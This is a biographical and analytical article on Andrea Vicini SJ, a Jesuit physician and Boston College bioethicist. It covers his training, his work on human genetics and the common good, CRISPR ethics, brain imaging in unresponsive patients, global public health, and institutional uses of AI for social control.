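# Andrea Vicini SJ: physician, Jesuit moral theologian and Boston College bioethicist

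## Medicine, Jesuit training and teaching in Naples, 1986 to 2011

Andrea Vicini SJ (born November 30, 1960, in Fidenza, near Parma in northern Italy) is a physician, Jesuit priest and Catholic moral theologian. He holds the Michael P. Walsh chair in bioethics at Boston College, a Jesuit university in Massachusetts, and chairs its Theology Department. Boston College still quoted him under both titles in spring 2026. His faculty page also lists him as co-chair of Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church (CTEWC), an international network of Catholic ethicists.

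SJ stands for the Society of Jesus, or Jesuits, a Catholic religious order founded in 1540 whose members train for many years and often teach. Moral theology, also called theological ethics, is the study of how people should live, drawing on reason and Christian faith. Theological bioethics is the branch that deals with medicine, health and the life sciences, and most of Vicini's work is in this field.

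### A doctor among the Jesuits

The dates of his training come from Vicini's own *Curriculum Vitae* (2023).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1986 | Doctor of Medicine (M.D.), University of Bologna |
| 1987 | Entry into the Society of Jesus |
| July 1991 | Specialization in pediatrics, University of Bologna |
| July 1992 | Bachelor of Philosophy, Aloisianum Institute, Padua |
| July 1995 | Bachelor of Theology (S.T.B.), Centre Sèvres, Paris |
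| 1996 | Ordination as a priest |
| December 2000 | Ph.D. in theological ethics, Boston College |
| May 2001 | Licentiate in sacred theology (S.T.L.), Weston Jesuit School of Theology |
| January 2007 | Doctorate in sacred theology (S.T.D.), Pontifical Faculty of Theology of Southern Italy, Naples |

Vicini received a second Bachelor of Philosophy, from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, in October 2013, twenty-one years after his first, when he was already working in Boston.

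Vicini explained why he chose medicine and the Jesuits in a profile that Boston College (2012) published shortly after he joined its School of Theology and Ministry. He went into medicine to heal people, and he chose pediatrics because it involves caring for the whole child and lets a doctor get to know the family. The Jesuits attracted him because they work with people in need around the world, through schools, social justice projects and contact between scientists and other religions and cultures.

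Vicini joined the Jesuits within about a year and a half of his medical degree. Italian medical graduates at that time needed roughly four more years of specialist training to become pediatricians, so he must have completed his specialization as a Jesuit. The order often lets recruits finish a professional qualification because it expects to put their training to use.

Jesuit training is long because the order moves its men between countries and jobs and wants them to be able to cope with these moves. A recruit starts with a two-year novitiate, a trial period of prayer, community life and humble work, often among the sick or poor, and then takes vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. Next he studies philosophy, where he learns to argue with people who don't share his faith. He then normally works full-time in a school or a social project, a stage called regency, which lets him and his superiors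 see whether he can hold a job and keep up a religious life at the same time. After that he studies theology to prepare for the priesthood. Some men go on to a doctorate. After several years of work, all of them return to prayer and study for a last period, called tertianship, before final vows.

Vicini's dates fit this order, except that they leave no room for a regency between philosophy and theology. He finished philosophy in July 1992 and theology in July 1995, and the theology course alone takes about three years. Perhaps his hospital years before 1991 took the place of the regency. This is a guess based on the dates, but it would explain both the missing stage and the late date of the specialization.

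Vicini published his only clinical research paper in 1987, the year he entered the Jesuits. He and eight colleagues studied how losing weight affected blood pressure in 219 obese children, and their five-page report appeared in the *Rivista Italiana di Pediatria*. The next article on his list of peer-reviewed journal work dates from 2003. By then he was writing about stem cells, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the care of the dying. That November he returned to childhood obesity at a Naples conference, this time as an ethicist.

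David Hollenbach SJ, a colleague in Boston, told Boston College that few specialists in medical ethics are, like Vicini, both physician and theologian. Vicini's clinical career was short, though. His list of professional appointments contains no hospital post, and he was a full-time student of philosophy or theology for most of the decade after he qualified in pediatrics. He probably took from medicine the training itself and a lasting interest in sick children. He spoke on neonatal intensive care in 2003 and on pediatric palliative care in 2010, and around the same time he edited a journal issue on genetic testing in minors.

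### Two doctorates and a licentiate

Vicini came to Boston College in 1996, the year of his ordination, on a tuition scholarship that lasted until 2000. He later said he had looked around the world and found no better program in theological ethics. He particularly remembered the meetings every other Friday where professors and students read papers to each other and continued arguments from class. In June 1998 he spoke on cloning to the Catholic Theological Society of America in Ottawa, and in April 1999 he gave a critical paper on genetics, in French, at a conference in Caen on Michel Foucault and medicine.

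After earning a Ph.D. in theological ethics at the end of 2000, he took two more degrees in what looks like the same subject. These were Church degrees, which differ from a Ph.D. mainly in the authority under which they are granted. A university grants a Ph.D. on its own civil authority, and the degree is accepted for academic posts anywhere. A faculty grants the S.T.B., S.T.L. and S.T.D., which students take in that order, in the name of the Holy See and under Vatican rules. They matter most to someone who intends to teach in one of the Church's own faculties. Under the rules John Paul II approved in 1979, a permanent teacher of theology in such a faculty would normally hold a Church doctorate, or at least a Church licentiate alongside another kind of doctorate.

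Vicini took up his post at a pontifical faculty in 2000, when his Ph.D. was nearly finished. He completed the S.T.L. five months after the Ph.D. and the S.T.D. in 2007, while teaching. Both doctoral theses deal with human genetics and the common good, and the second won the prize for the best dissertation of 2007–2008 in his section of the Naples faculty.

Accounts differ on where Vicini earned his licentiate. He and the 2012 profile both credit it to Weston Jesuit School of Theology, while Boston College's current faculty page calls him an alumnus with an S.T.L. as well as a Ph.D. The two accounts are compatible. Weston was an independent school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2001, but in 2008 it became part of Boston College, as the core of the new School of Theology and Ministry, and the university has since treated Weston's graduates as its own. Vicini joined the staff of the new school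 in 2011.

### Naples

The Pontifical Faculty of Theology of Southern Italy has two sections, and Vicini taught in San Luigi, which the Jesuits run. He counts eleven years there as a full-time theological ethicist and lists three ranks: *docente incaricato* (lecturer on appointment) from 2000 to 2004, *docente aggiunto* (roughly assistant professor) from 2004 to 2008, and *docente associato* (associate professor) from 2008 to 2011. He received the last promotion the year after his S.T.D.

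Vicini's appointment in Naples lasted eleven years, but he seems to have taught there for only about eight or nine. His first Naples courses date from spring 2001, and he lists none after 2009. In autumn 2009 he went to Boston College, where he spent a year as Gasson Professor and a second year as a visitor.

His main regular course, taught in the autumn, was on the moral theology of bodily life, which covers birth, health and death. He also taught shorter courses on the beginning of life, the end of life, genetic technology, sexuality and natural law. He taught several courses with colleagues, including one on how moral theologians should use the Bible and a seminar on Habermas with seven other teachers.

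Vicini did much of his work outside the faculty. In 2003 alone he gave eighteen academic lectures, to audiences including Lutheran pastors, population geneticists and a seminar of believers and secular intellectuals at Assisi. Italians argued over bioethics for most of the decade, and his topics closely followed the debate. Parliament passed a restrictive law on assisted reproduction in 2004, and that November he spoke at a meeting on whether it needed redoing. On June 1, 2005, less than two weeks before a referendum on the law, he took part in a debate at the University of Naples on the status of the embryo. In 2009 the death of Eluana Englaro, a woman in a vegetative state whose father had won the right in court to stop her feeding, set off a political fight over living wills. Vicini lectured on living wills at least three times in the first half of that year.

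He kept some contact with working doctors. From 2002 to 2008 he sat on the ethics committee of Azienda Sanitaria Locale Napoli 1, the city's public health authority, and he was the committee's vice president in the last year. Such committees in Italy vet clinical trials and advise on hard cases. For three academic years, from 2002 to 2005, he also met monthly in Rome with a group of physicians at the chaplaincy of La Sapienza university to discuss the first ethical problems they faced on the wards. From 2007 to 2009 he was president of an association of lay people and Jesuits for the city of Naples.

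### Albania, Paris, Chad and Chiapas

Vicini also held two visiting posts while teaching in Naples, though both involved less teaching than their dates suggest. He was visiting professor at the Theological Institute in Shkodër, Albania, from 2001 to 2011, and his course list includes four spring courses there, in 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2007. The first introduced Christian perspectives in bioethics, and the other three covered the moral theology of bodily life, which he also taught in Naples. Albania's communist government had outlawed religion from 1967 to 1990, so Catholic theology was starting again there almost from nothing. He held the other post from 2009 to 2011 at the Centre Sèvres, the Jesuit faculty in Paris where he had studied for the priesthood, and taught a course on sexual ethics there twice. He also taught bioethics at a medical faculty in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, in the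 summer of 2008.

Mexico influenced his writing more. He spent part of spring 2006 there, teaching bioethics in Torreón and Monterrey and lecturing in Guadalajara, and published articles on abortion and euthanasia in two Mexican journals that year. Vicini (2011), *Living with Indigenous Communities in Chiapas, Mexico*, is a chapter in a volume on ethnography as a way of doing Christian ethics. Chiapas is Mexico's southernmost state and one of its poorest, with a large Maya population. Ethnography is the anthropologist's method of living among people and writing down what one learns from them. Theologians who use it treat those people's lives as a source for ethics, whereas a more traditional author might use them to illustrate a principle already settled.

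The chapter's subtitle is *The Transformative Power of Poverty and Suffering*. One could object that crediting poverty with such power can make deprivation sound useful, especially when the writer is a visitor who can leave. Vicini seems to have later shifted the emphasis to what people in Chiapas do about their situation. When he spoke about Chiapas to Boston College students on an immersion program in 2013 and 2016, his titles referred to "transformative practices".

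He later turned what he learned in such places into a point of method. In a 2012 interview with Boston College, he said that a theologian facing an ethical question has to combine the insights of theologians past and present, the teaching of the magisterium (the Catholic Church's official teaching authority, held by the pope and the bishops), and people's experience. In his view, including experience ensures that the particular case is considered along with the universal rule. He did not say in that interview what a theologian should do when experience and official teaching conflict, which is the source of much of the difficulty in Catholic bioethics, for example over contraception or in vitro fertilization.

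### From social ethics to bioethics

Vicini taught one of his Naples courses, *The Common Good: From Social Ethics to Bioethics*, in 2002 and again in 2005. Its title describes fairly well what he was trying to do in those years. Social ethics here means Catholic social teaching, which covers society, work, politics and the economy. Historians usually date it from *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical (a major papal teaching letter) on the condition of workers. One of its central ideas is the common good, the shared social conditions that allow all people, as groups and as individuals, to flourish. A public health service is an example, since nobody can secure one alone.

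Bioethics in the English-speaking world has tended to start instead with the autonomy of the patient, who must understand what doctors or researchers propose and be free to refuse. Vicini was already discussing the two ideas together as a doctoral student, in a 1999 book chapter on the use of genetic information.

Vicini then found a case in southern Italy, where geneticists were studying isolated populations in the Cilento, a hilly district south of Naples, and in Ogliastra in Sardinia. Inherited diseases are easier to trace in families who have intermarried for generations. In such villages, one person's DNA reveals a good deal about the neighbors, but that person, however well informed, cannot consent on their behalf. In May 2003 Vicini spoke to the researchers in Sardinia, in a talk whose title described a move from autonomy to the promotion of the common good. In January 2004 he presented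 the Cilento case to the Society of Christian Ethics in Chicago.

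## Human genetics and the common good

Vicini's talk on the Cilento villages came midway through a project that began with *The Use of Genetic Information: Autonomy and the Common Good*, a nine-page chapter published in 1999 in an American collection on privacy and constitutional law. American lawmakers at the time treated genetic data largely as a privacy problem. Thomas Shannon, an ethicist writing in the journal *Theological Studies*, pointed readers to a list of proposed laws and to a 1997 article titled "Genetic Privacy Bills Proliferate". Supporters of such bills reasoned that employers and insurers could not hold a test result against people if they needed permission to see it. Vicini accepted the value of autonomy but thought it covered too little.

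### Three theses and a book

Vicini wrote three theses on genetics between 2000 and 2007. His Ph.D. thesis, *The Ethics of Genetic Technology: Knowledge, the Common Good, and Healing*, used the Human Genome Project, the 13-year international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, as its case. A donor's consent to give blood does not settle who may read the sequence, who may patent the genes in it, or whether the taxpayers who funded the project will ever get treatments from it. These questions were in dispute while he was writing, because the public laboratories released their data free and a private company, Celera, planned to sell access to its own.

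In his 2001 licentiate thesis, Vicini discussed the metaphors people use for genetics, criticisms of the field and what the Bible might contribute. In his 2007 S.T.D. thesis, he returned to genetic information and proposed what he called a "critical promotion of the common good".

A year later he published his only single-author book, *Genetica umana e bene comune* (Human Genetics and the Common Good) (Vicini, 2008). It covers the subjects of all three theses in 578 pages, 73 of them bibliography. A Brazilian translation followed in 2011. His 2023 publication list includes no English edition, so readers of English mostly know the argument from his essays.

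Vicini divides the book into three parts, according to the description carried by the bookseller Libreria Coletti. The first covers the main turning points in the history of the common good. Histories of the idea usually start with Aristotle, who thought a city exists so that its citizens can live well, and continue with Thomas Aquinas, who made the common good the purpose of law. Modern popes then applied it to wages, property and relations between states.

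In the second part, Vicini turns to genetic information, moving from a single genetic disease to the genome project and then to testing and screening. Doctors test one person who has a reason to ask, but they offer screening to a whole population. Screening therefore affects more people, and one patient's consent resolves fewer of the issues it raises. Vicini then applies the principle to these problems, to the political and economic choices that governments and companies had made, and to the work of other ethicists.

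The third part deals with metaphors and with the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In the 1990s, scientists and journalists often called the genome a blueprint or the book of life, phrases that suggest genes determine more about a person than they do. Foucault used the word "biopower" for the way modern states govern people by managing their births, health and deaths. Vicini uses these ideas to examine how people come to see themselves as the product of their genes, and how doctors define disease and practise medicine. This part is mostly a critique, which explains why he put "critical" in the title of his thesis. It would probably disappoint a reader hoping for a finished policy on genetic testing.

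### What the common good adds to consent

Taken together, the plan of the book, his work on isolated villages and his later essays give an argument in five steps.

1. Genetic information always concerns more than one person: the relatives of anyone who takes a test and, as in the Cilento, the neighbors.
2. Consent protects only the person who gives it. Vicini credits respect for autonomy with bringing in informed consent and holding back paternalistic doctors.
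3. Many of the largest decisions come before any patient signs a form. Governments and companies choose which diseases to study, which tests to sell and who will pay.
4. These choices need a standard of their own. Vicini proposes a good "of all and for all", which a program would fail if it raised average health but left one group out.
5. Officials can abuse this standard. The eugenicists of the twentieth century sterilized people in the name of public health. Anyone who appeals to the common good therefore has to ask who is defining disease and who claims to speak for the public.

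A defender of consent could reply that doctors can easily accommodate relatives by treating a test result as belonging to the whole family and giving each member a claim to know it. This seems right for a family of five, but it works less well for a village of two thousand. It also doesn't address the price of a test or which diseases researchers study, so the third step is probably the strongest part of Vicini's case.

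A 2006 article in Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association of the United States, made a similar argument, that Christian bioethics was turning into a form of social ethics. It too used the Human Genome Project as its example, and contrasted the project with the unequal health care people receive around the world.

### Is the principle too general?

The Salesian moral theologian Paolo Carlotti (2008) reviewed the book in *Rassegna di teologia*, where Vicini often published. The review is ten pages, which is long for a review and suggests that Carlotti took the book seriously. But Italian moral theology is a small field, and Vicini had reviewed one of Carlotti's books in the same journal in 2003 and reviewed two more elsewhere in 2011.

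A standing objection to any ethics of the common good is that the phrase is too loose to decide anything. In *Una relectura de la noción de bien común*, a study of the idea in economics, Octavio Groppa of the Catholic University of Argentina concedes that people often use it broadly or vaguely. He also reports that many scholars would drop it because they think it depends on a metaphysics that nobody will take up again. Groppa wants to keep the idea and reinterpret it for the present.

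Vicini gives a partial reply in a later essay on gene editing (2020). He treats principles as one resource among several, alongside attention to the person who acts, to how that person decides, and to virtues such as prudence. On this view, nobody should expect a principle alone to settle a case.

I think the objection still holds despite this reply in at least one kind of case, and Sardinia, where Vicini spoke to geneticists in 2003, provides an example.

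Beta thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, is common on the island. From the 1970s, doctors there offered couples carrier tests, and then prenatal diagnosis if both partners carried the gene. Births of affected children fell from about one in 250 to about one in 4,000, largely because couples freely chose to end affected pregnancies. A health economist could say that the program served the common good because it spared suffering and left more blood and money for living patients. A Catholic moralist would answer that it excluded the affected fetuses from the "all" whose good is at stake. Both use Vicini's principle but disagree about who counts, which the principle does not specify.

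### Stem cells and the embryo

The same disagreement lay behind the dispute over stem cells. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any tissue of the body, and in 2003 researchers obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old. In *Ethical Issues and Approaches in Stem Cell Research* (2003), Vicini reviewed the science and the policies that Europe and the United States had based on it. He noted that governments were setting up special committees, and that a few of these included opposing ethical positions in their reports without resolving them. He proposed that stem cell research would benefit from an "ethics of risk".

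The magisterium had already taken a firmer line. John Paul II said in August 2000 that techniques that destroy human embryos are morally unacceptable, even when the aim is to heal. The Vatican repeated this judgment in *Dignitas personae*, its December 2008 instruction on bioethics, released some months after Vicini's book. According to a summary by the Catholic organization Opus Dei, the instruction draws on reason as well as faith and addresses everyone who seeks the truth, so the Vatican meant its argument about the embryo for non-Catholics too.

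An ethics of risk, which weighs possible harms against possible benefits, can reach the same conclusion as a flat prohibition, which rules out such weighing. In his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium vitae*, John Paul II argued that the mere probability that an embryo is a person is enough to forbid killing it. This is itself an argument about risk, like the rule that a hunter must not shoot at a moving bush if a person might be behind it. Someone who gives great weight to the chance of killing a person will agree with the pope, but someone who gives more weight to the patients who may die without a treatment could disagree. Vicini's abstract endorses neither weighting, so his proposal, as he summarized it, neither restates nor contradicts the official position.

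### "Playing God" and the moral agent

Vicini's interest in metaphors extended to his work on newer technologies. In *O futuro da Bioética*, Vicini and Keenan (2011) warned that a new biotechnology usually arrives with optimistic, even triumphant, rhetoric. Their example was synthetic biology, whose practitioners spoke of cells as hardware and the genetic code as software.

Vicini (2020) begins *Reflecting on CRISPR Gene Editing* by adopting the editing metaphor that came with CRISPR, a technique for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place. Genes contain misspellings, he says, and need editing just as writers do. Later he qualifies the comparison by pointing out that RNA molecules and the environment of the cell still affect what a gene does after scientists correct it. CRISPR can also miss its target, because a genome as large as the human one contains many sequences that closely resemble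 the intended sequence.

People often object that scientists who change genes are "playing God", or taking a power that belongs to God alone. Vicini draws on two groups of theologians to answer this objection. Allen Verhey and Cynthia Crysdale keep the phrase but argue that humans should play God responsibly. Karl Rahner and Philip Hefner describe human beings as "co-creators" whose creative power is a gift from God. When people use that power for the good of creation, they share in God's continuing work. Both approaches lead Vicini to focus on the moral agent, the person who decides. He wants people to ask who they are, what they are aiming at, by what means, in what circumstances and with what foreseeable results.

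These questions are easier to discuss than whether a technique trespasses on God's territory. But "co-creator" lacks the limit that the original objection contained, so someone has to supply one. Vicini's account also assumes that human beings can make rational, responsible and wise decisions, though his own essay contains evidence against relying on this. He recalls the Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos, notes that amateur biologists can easily get the materials, and admits that humanity has a poor record of protecting the environment. He proposes public debate and national and international regulation, which seems sensible, though it shifts the problem of deciding wisely from scientists to governments.

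### Patients and descendants

In *Correggere il genoma con crispr*, an essay for the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, Vicini (2021) relies on two distinctions. The first is between therapy, which treats a disease, and enhancement, which alters a healthy person. The second is between somatic changes, which are made to adult cells and end with the patient, and germline changes, which are made to eggs, sperm or embryos and are inherited by descendants.

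The two distinctions are independent of each other. Editing the blood cells of a sick adult is somatic therapy, and strengthening an athlete's muscles would be somatic enhancement. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui edited healthy embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. His experiment crossed both lines, because he had no disease to cure and any children of the resulting babies could inherit the change.

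Vicini is cautious about germline editing without ruling it out forever. He argues that any experiment on germline cells or embryos should be examined critically, out of prudence and concern for the vulnerable and future generations. *Dignitas personae* is stricter. It accepts somatic therapy in principle but rejects germline therapy in the present state of research, chiefly because of the danger to the child. That judgment depends partly on the technique's safety, which can improve.

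David Albert Jones, director of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre in Oxford, agrees that the Church has little definitive teaching here and that Vatican statements have left the key questions open. He thinks some limits would remain even if the techniques became safer. A doctor who alters the genome for the sake of future generations cannot identify the people who would otherwise have been ill, so Jones does not think the word "therapy" applies. One could reply that an embryo already exists when someone edits it, and that Catholics in particular should be willing to call it a patient. Jones's argument is stronger against editing eggs and sperm, because nobody exists yet to be treated.

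Vicini brings up a similar dispute between two Protestant theologians who both compare gene editing to a yellow traffic light. Ted Peters would look both ways and drive on. Gilbert Meilaender asks whether some research should never take place, whatever its benefits. Vicini follows his suggestion that virtue matters but does not answer Meilaender's question.

### The beta thalassemia trial

The essays of 2020 and 2021 are mostly about what CRISPR might do. The next one, *Is Gene Editing a Blessing or a Curse?* (Vicini, 2022), written for the Christian magazine *Sojourners*, opens with results from patients, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals and CRISPR Therapeutics had presented that June. The two companies had treated 44 people with beta thalassemia, whose bodies make too little working hemoglobin and who in severe cases need frequent transfusions. Afterwards, 42 of them needed no transfusions.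 Of the 31 people treated for sickle cell disease, none still had the attacks of pain that often put such patients in the hospital.

Doctors take blood-forming stem cells from the patient and edit them to produce fetal hemoglobin, the kind the body makes before birth. They then clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. This is therapy on somatic cells, with a patient who can consent, so it is the easier case under both of Vicini's distinctions. It still raises a problem about descendants, because the chemotherapy can leave patients infertile. In a 2011 Theological Studies article on the same problem in cancer patients, Vicini and Paul Lauritzen argued that transplanting ovarian tissue to preserve fertility raises new questions for Catholic teaching on reproduction.

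Britain licensed the treatment, now sold as Casgevy, for sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia in November 2023. Johnson (2023) reported in *The ethical dilemma of gene editing* that the United States approved it for sickle cell disease in December, making it the country's first medicine based on gene editing. The United States approved it for beta thalassemia in January 2024, and the European Union approved both uses the next month.

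Vertex set an American list price of $2.2 million per patient. England's National Health Service agreed to fund the treatment for thalassemia in August 2024 and for sickle cell disease in January 2025, at a confidential discount. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, speakers at an international summit in 2023 had already doubted whether the people who need such therapies would get them. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist in California, told the National Press Foundation that nearly all clinical development of CRISPR was happening in the United States, New Zealand and Europe. Sickle cell disease is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could carry out the procedure even if the drug were free.

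The common good addresses the problem of access, which would remain even if every patient in the trial had fully consented. In *Social Justice and the Promotion of the Common Good in Medical Missions*, Vicini (2019) distinguishes inequalities in health, which societies tolerate, from inequities, which arise when people lack essential care because of their race, class or physical condition. He argues that people of goodwill should refuse to accept inequities. A child in Nigeria who goes without treatment that a child in London receives seems a clear example.

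It is harder to say what a health ministry should do about it. In his 2020 essay, Vicini gives a rough order of priorities, calling for stronger health systems in every country and noting that promoting health takes more than editing genes. If a ministry could pay either for gene editing for a handful of patients or for newborn screening and cheap daily drugs for thousands, these priorities suggest choosing the screening and drugs. That choice would also leave the cure, for now, mainly in the countries that can already afford it.

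## Boston College since 2009: the bioethics chair, public health and artificial intelligence

Vicini returned to Boston College in autumn 2009 for a year in the Gasson chair. The university created the chair in 1979 for a distinguished Jesuit scholar in any discipline, and its *Gasson Chair* page describes it as the oldest endowed professorship there. He stayed in 2010–2011 as a visiting assistant professor in the Theology Department. In 2011 he left the Naples faculty and became associate professor at the School of Theology and Ministry, where he taught fundamental moral theology, bioethics and human sexuality.

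According to his curriculum vitae, Vicini also ran the Master of Divinity program there for a year, served as interim chair of the ecclesiastical faculty (the part of the school that grants Church degrees) for two years, and ran the S.T.D. program for two years. In September 2018 he received the *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"), the Vatican clearance that a Church faculty needs before it can give someone a permanent senior post, and became *professor ordinarius*, or full professor. His Naples doctorate helped qualify him for this rank.

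He spent 2015–2016 at the Center of Theological Inquiry in Princeton, on a fellowship about what the search for life beyond Earth might mean for society. NASA's astrobiology program and the John Templeton Foundation supported the work. He published an article on the subject in La Civiltà Cattolica in 2017, but it has remained a sideline for him.

### The Walsh chair and the Theology Department

In 2019 Vicini moved to the Theology Department as a full professor and took the Michael P. Walsh chair in bioethics. The chair is named after a Jesuit biologist who was president of Boston College from 1958 to 1968.

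John Paris SJ held the chair before Vicini, and Boston College lists him as its emeritus holder. Paris worked mainly on medicine and the law. He published over 100 articles and, according to Xavier University's *John Paris, S.J.* profile, served as a consultant and expert witness in many landmark American cases. One concerned Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father won the right in 1976 to have her taken off a ventilator. Paris also wrote about what doctors and parents should decide for gravely ill newborns. Vicini has mostly written about the health of whole populations, though as a pediatrician he could easily have continued Paris's work.

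Vicini became department chair in 2022. Theology had only 48 majors and 44 minors in 2023–2024. Boston College's *Theology Department launches new minors and expanded major* reports that in 2024 he announced new minors in Catholic education and theology, theology and philosophy, and interreligious studies. The department also added credit hours and an optional thesis to its major.

Vicini cited enrollment in two courses as evidence that students wanted to combine theology with philosophy: PULSE, with more than 330 undergraduates, and Perspectives on Western Culture, with 700. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both courses also satisfy the university's compulsory requirements in the two subjects. Still, a student who enjoyed one of them is more likely to add a few courses than to change majors, so minors were probably the sensible offering.

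Boston College added a minor in theology, science and technology in 2025. The college's *Interdisciplinary minor in Theology, Science, and Technology* lists a three-credit senior seminar and five electives, or 18 credits if each elective carries the usual three. The electives are one science with a lab, one course in technology or applied science, two on science and technology in context, and one on theology and science. Theology is thus a fairly small part of the coursework, and the seminar has to tie the rest together. The department limited the first cohort to 15 students. Vicini credited Jeffrey Cooley, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, with getting the minor approved.

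### Brain scans and unresponsive patients

In 2012, Vicini told Boston College that theologians must combine tradition, the magisterium and people's experience. He was then about to publish an article on patients with severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show signs of awareness so slight and intermittent that doctors at the bedside can miss them.

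Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) offers another way to look, by tracking blood flow in the brain, which rises in the areas a person is using. In a 2011 interview with the Boisi Center, Boston College's institute for religion and public life, Vicini explained that researchers had spoken to apparently vegetative patients, or shown them pictures, and seen the same responses as in healthy people. In the best-known experiment, in 2010, Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked 54 patients to imagine playing tennis or walking through their homes, two tasks that activate different parts of the brain. Five patients could do it on request, and one used the two tasks to answer yes-or-no questions.

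Vicini hoped that doctors might one day ask such patients what they wanted, but he called this goal far-fetched for the time being. The scans gave many false positives and false negatives, and he thought researchers would need to combine them with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported using fMRI, electrical recordings or both to test 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands. They found that about one in four was following instructions mentally, a much larger group than the "few" patients Vicini had in mind.

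All three parts of his method appear in the interview. He drew on the Christian tradition for the view of dying as a process, and for the idea that life is a good but "not an absolute good", so a patient may refuse treatment that is too burdensome or out of proportion to its benefits. He drew on the magisterium for John Paul II's advice to consider patients within their families, including the burden that treatment puts on the family. The experience he used came from his own care of patients and from what other clinicians told him. The Boisi Center's *New Imaging Technologies at the End of Life* (2011), an account of the talk he gave that day, also mentions the strain on relatives who do not know whether the patient is aware of them.

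In *Imaging in Severe Disorders of Consciousness*, Vicini (2012) brought these strands together through relationality, the idea that people are who they are partly through their relationships with others. A doctor who accepts this will want to know whether part of the brain responds, but also who visits the patient, whether there is a good rehabilitation center nearby, and how much the family can manage at home.

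The idea that relationships make people who they are could suggest that a patient whom nobody visits counts for less. Vicini's wording in the interview mostly avoids this problem. He said that caring relationships *strengthen* a person's consciousness and identity, which implies that a lonely patient already has both and needs more care.

In the interview, Vicini did not mention the feeding tube, the hardest part of the subject. In March 2004 John Paul II said that giving food and water to vegetative patients, even by tube, is ordinary care and in principle obligatory, and the Vatican repeated this in 2007. Until then, many Catholic moralists had treated the tube as a medical treatment that a patient or family could refuse. Recent official teaching therefore conflicts with a large part of the tradition, and often with families' experience. Vicini knew the dispute well, having lectured on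 living wills in Italy during the Englaro case. Better scans would make the conflict worse, because a patient who can answer questions might ask for the tube to be removed.

### From patients to populations

Audience members at the 2011 talk objected that most patients could not afford the scans. Vicini had similar concerns. That year he published two articles on justice in health care, one on how to allocate scarce resources, and in 2012 he told Boston College that he would like to teach public health.

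His main partner in this field has been Philip Landrigan, a pediatrician who studied lead poisoning in American children in the 1970s and came to Boston College in 2018 to start a public health program. Landrigan had just co-chaired a commission for *The Lancet* that attributed about nine million deaths a year to pollution, over 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. He and Vicini edited *Ethics of Global Public Health* (2021), on climate change, pollution and the health of the poor. They then edited *The Rising Global Cancer Pandemic* (2022) with the cancer epidemiologist Kurt Straif. Vicini wrote the last chapter of the 2021 book with Paul Farmer, the American doctor who co-founded Partners In Health and spent his career treating the poor in Haiti and Rwanda. Farmer died in February 2022, and the next year Vicini wrote a chapter on what theologians could learn from him.

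In "Environmental Ethics as Bioethics", a 2018 chapter, Vicini and the theologian Tobias Winright argue that pollution and climate change belong to medical ethics and are not a separate subject for environmentalists. Lead poisoning shows why this makes sense. A doctor can treat a poisoned child correctly, with the parents' full consent, and the child can still get sick again after going home to the same contaminated dust.

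A hospital ethicist might fairly object that theologians have no special knowledge of emissions limits, which is presumably why Vicini has worked with people like Landrigan and Straif. The objection that including pollution stretches bioethics until it covers everything seems weaker. Bioethicists already discuss who should get a scarce organ, and a decision about where to put a smelter can affect the health of far more people.

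In the cancer volume, Vicini wrote about inequities between countries. Cervical cancer is a good example. A vaccine and regular screening can prevent most cases, yet about nine in ten deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, largely because women there cannot get either.

During the pandemic, Vicini applied the common good to public health. Between 2020 and 2022 he wrote about COVID-19, vaccines and drug patents for theologians, the Jesuits' magazine and the Italian Catholic newspaper *Avvenire*. A short piece from January 2021 was about the "Swiss cheese model", in which every precaution has holes, like a slice of cheese, and only several together keep the virus out. The model suits his ethics because nobody can provide all the precautions alone.

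Vicini became a fellow of the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy for occupational and environmental health, in 2021. Landrigan, a former president of the academy, led the Minderoo-Monaco Commission, whose 215-page report on plastics and human health Vicini co-wrote with dozens of scientists and other scholars. His own contribution to the report, published in 2023, cannot be identified. The commission found that plastics harm people at every stage, from oil and gas extraction to waste, with young children at particular risk. It estimated the health-related costs of producing plastic at more than $250 billion for 2015 and called for a treaty that would cap production. In 2025 Vicini returned to the subject as a theologian, co-editing *Plastic Pollution, Theological Ethics, and the Call of Laudato Si'*, whose title refers to Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

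Since 2015 Vicini has published a series of studies with Allen Shaughnessy, Ashley Duggan and others on what young family doctors write about their own work. The first was about how these doctors learn to communicate with patients, and two from 2023 were about trust. The studies are probably his closest contact with clinical practice in Boston, although the Boisi Center introduced him in 2011 as "a practicing pediatrician".

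### Artificial intelligence and social control

Vicini's work on artificial intelligence began with a 2020 article on its use in health care. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Control*, Vicini (2022) argued that institutions were adopting AI in ways that amount to social control and are ethically problematic. His examples were facial recognition, the justice system and the workplace. The article appeared in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, and deals with systems that watch and sort people.

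All three were causing problems at the time. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face to a security video. Judges in several American states used software that scored how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica found that one such program had wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Warehouse companies used software to time workers and flag the slow ones.

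The article's keywords include "biopower," a term Vicini had borrowed from Foucault for his book on genetics. His argument about genetic information is easy to apply here. A person who walks past a camera has not consented to a face search, and one person's refusal would not protect the neighbors. The important decisions are made earlier, when a city buys the system or an employer decides what to measure.

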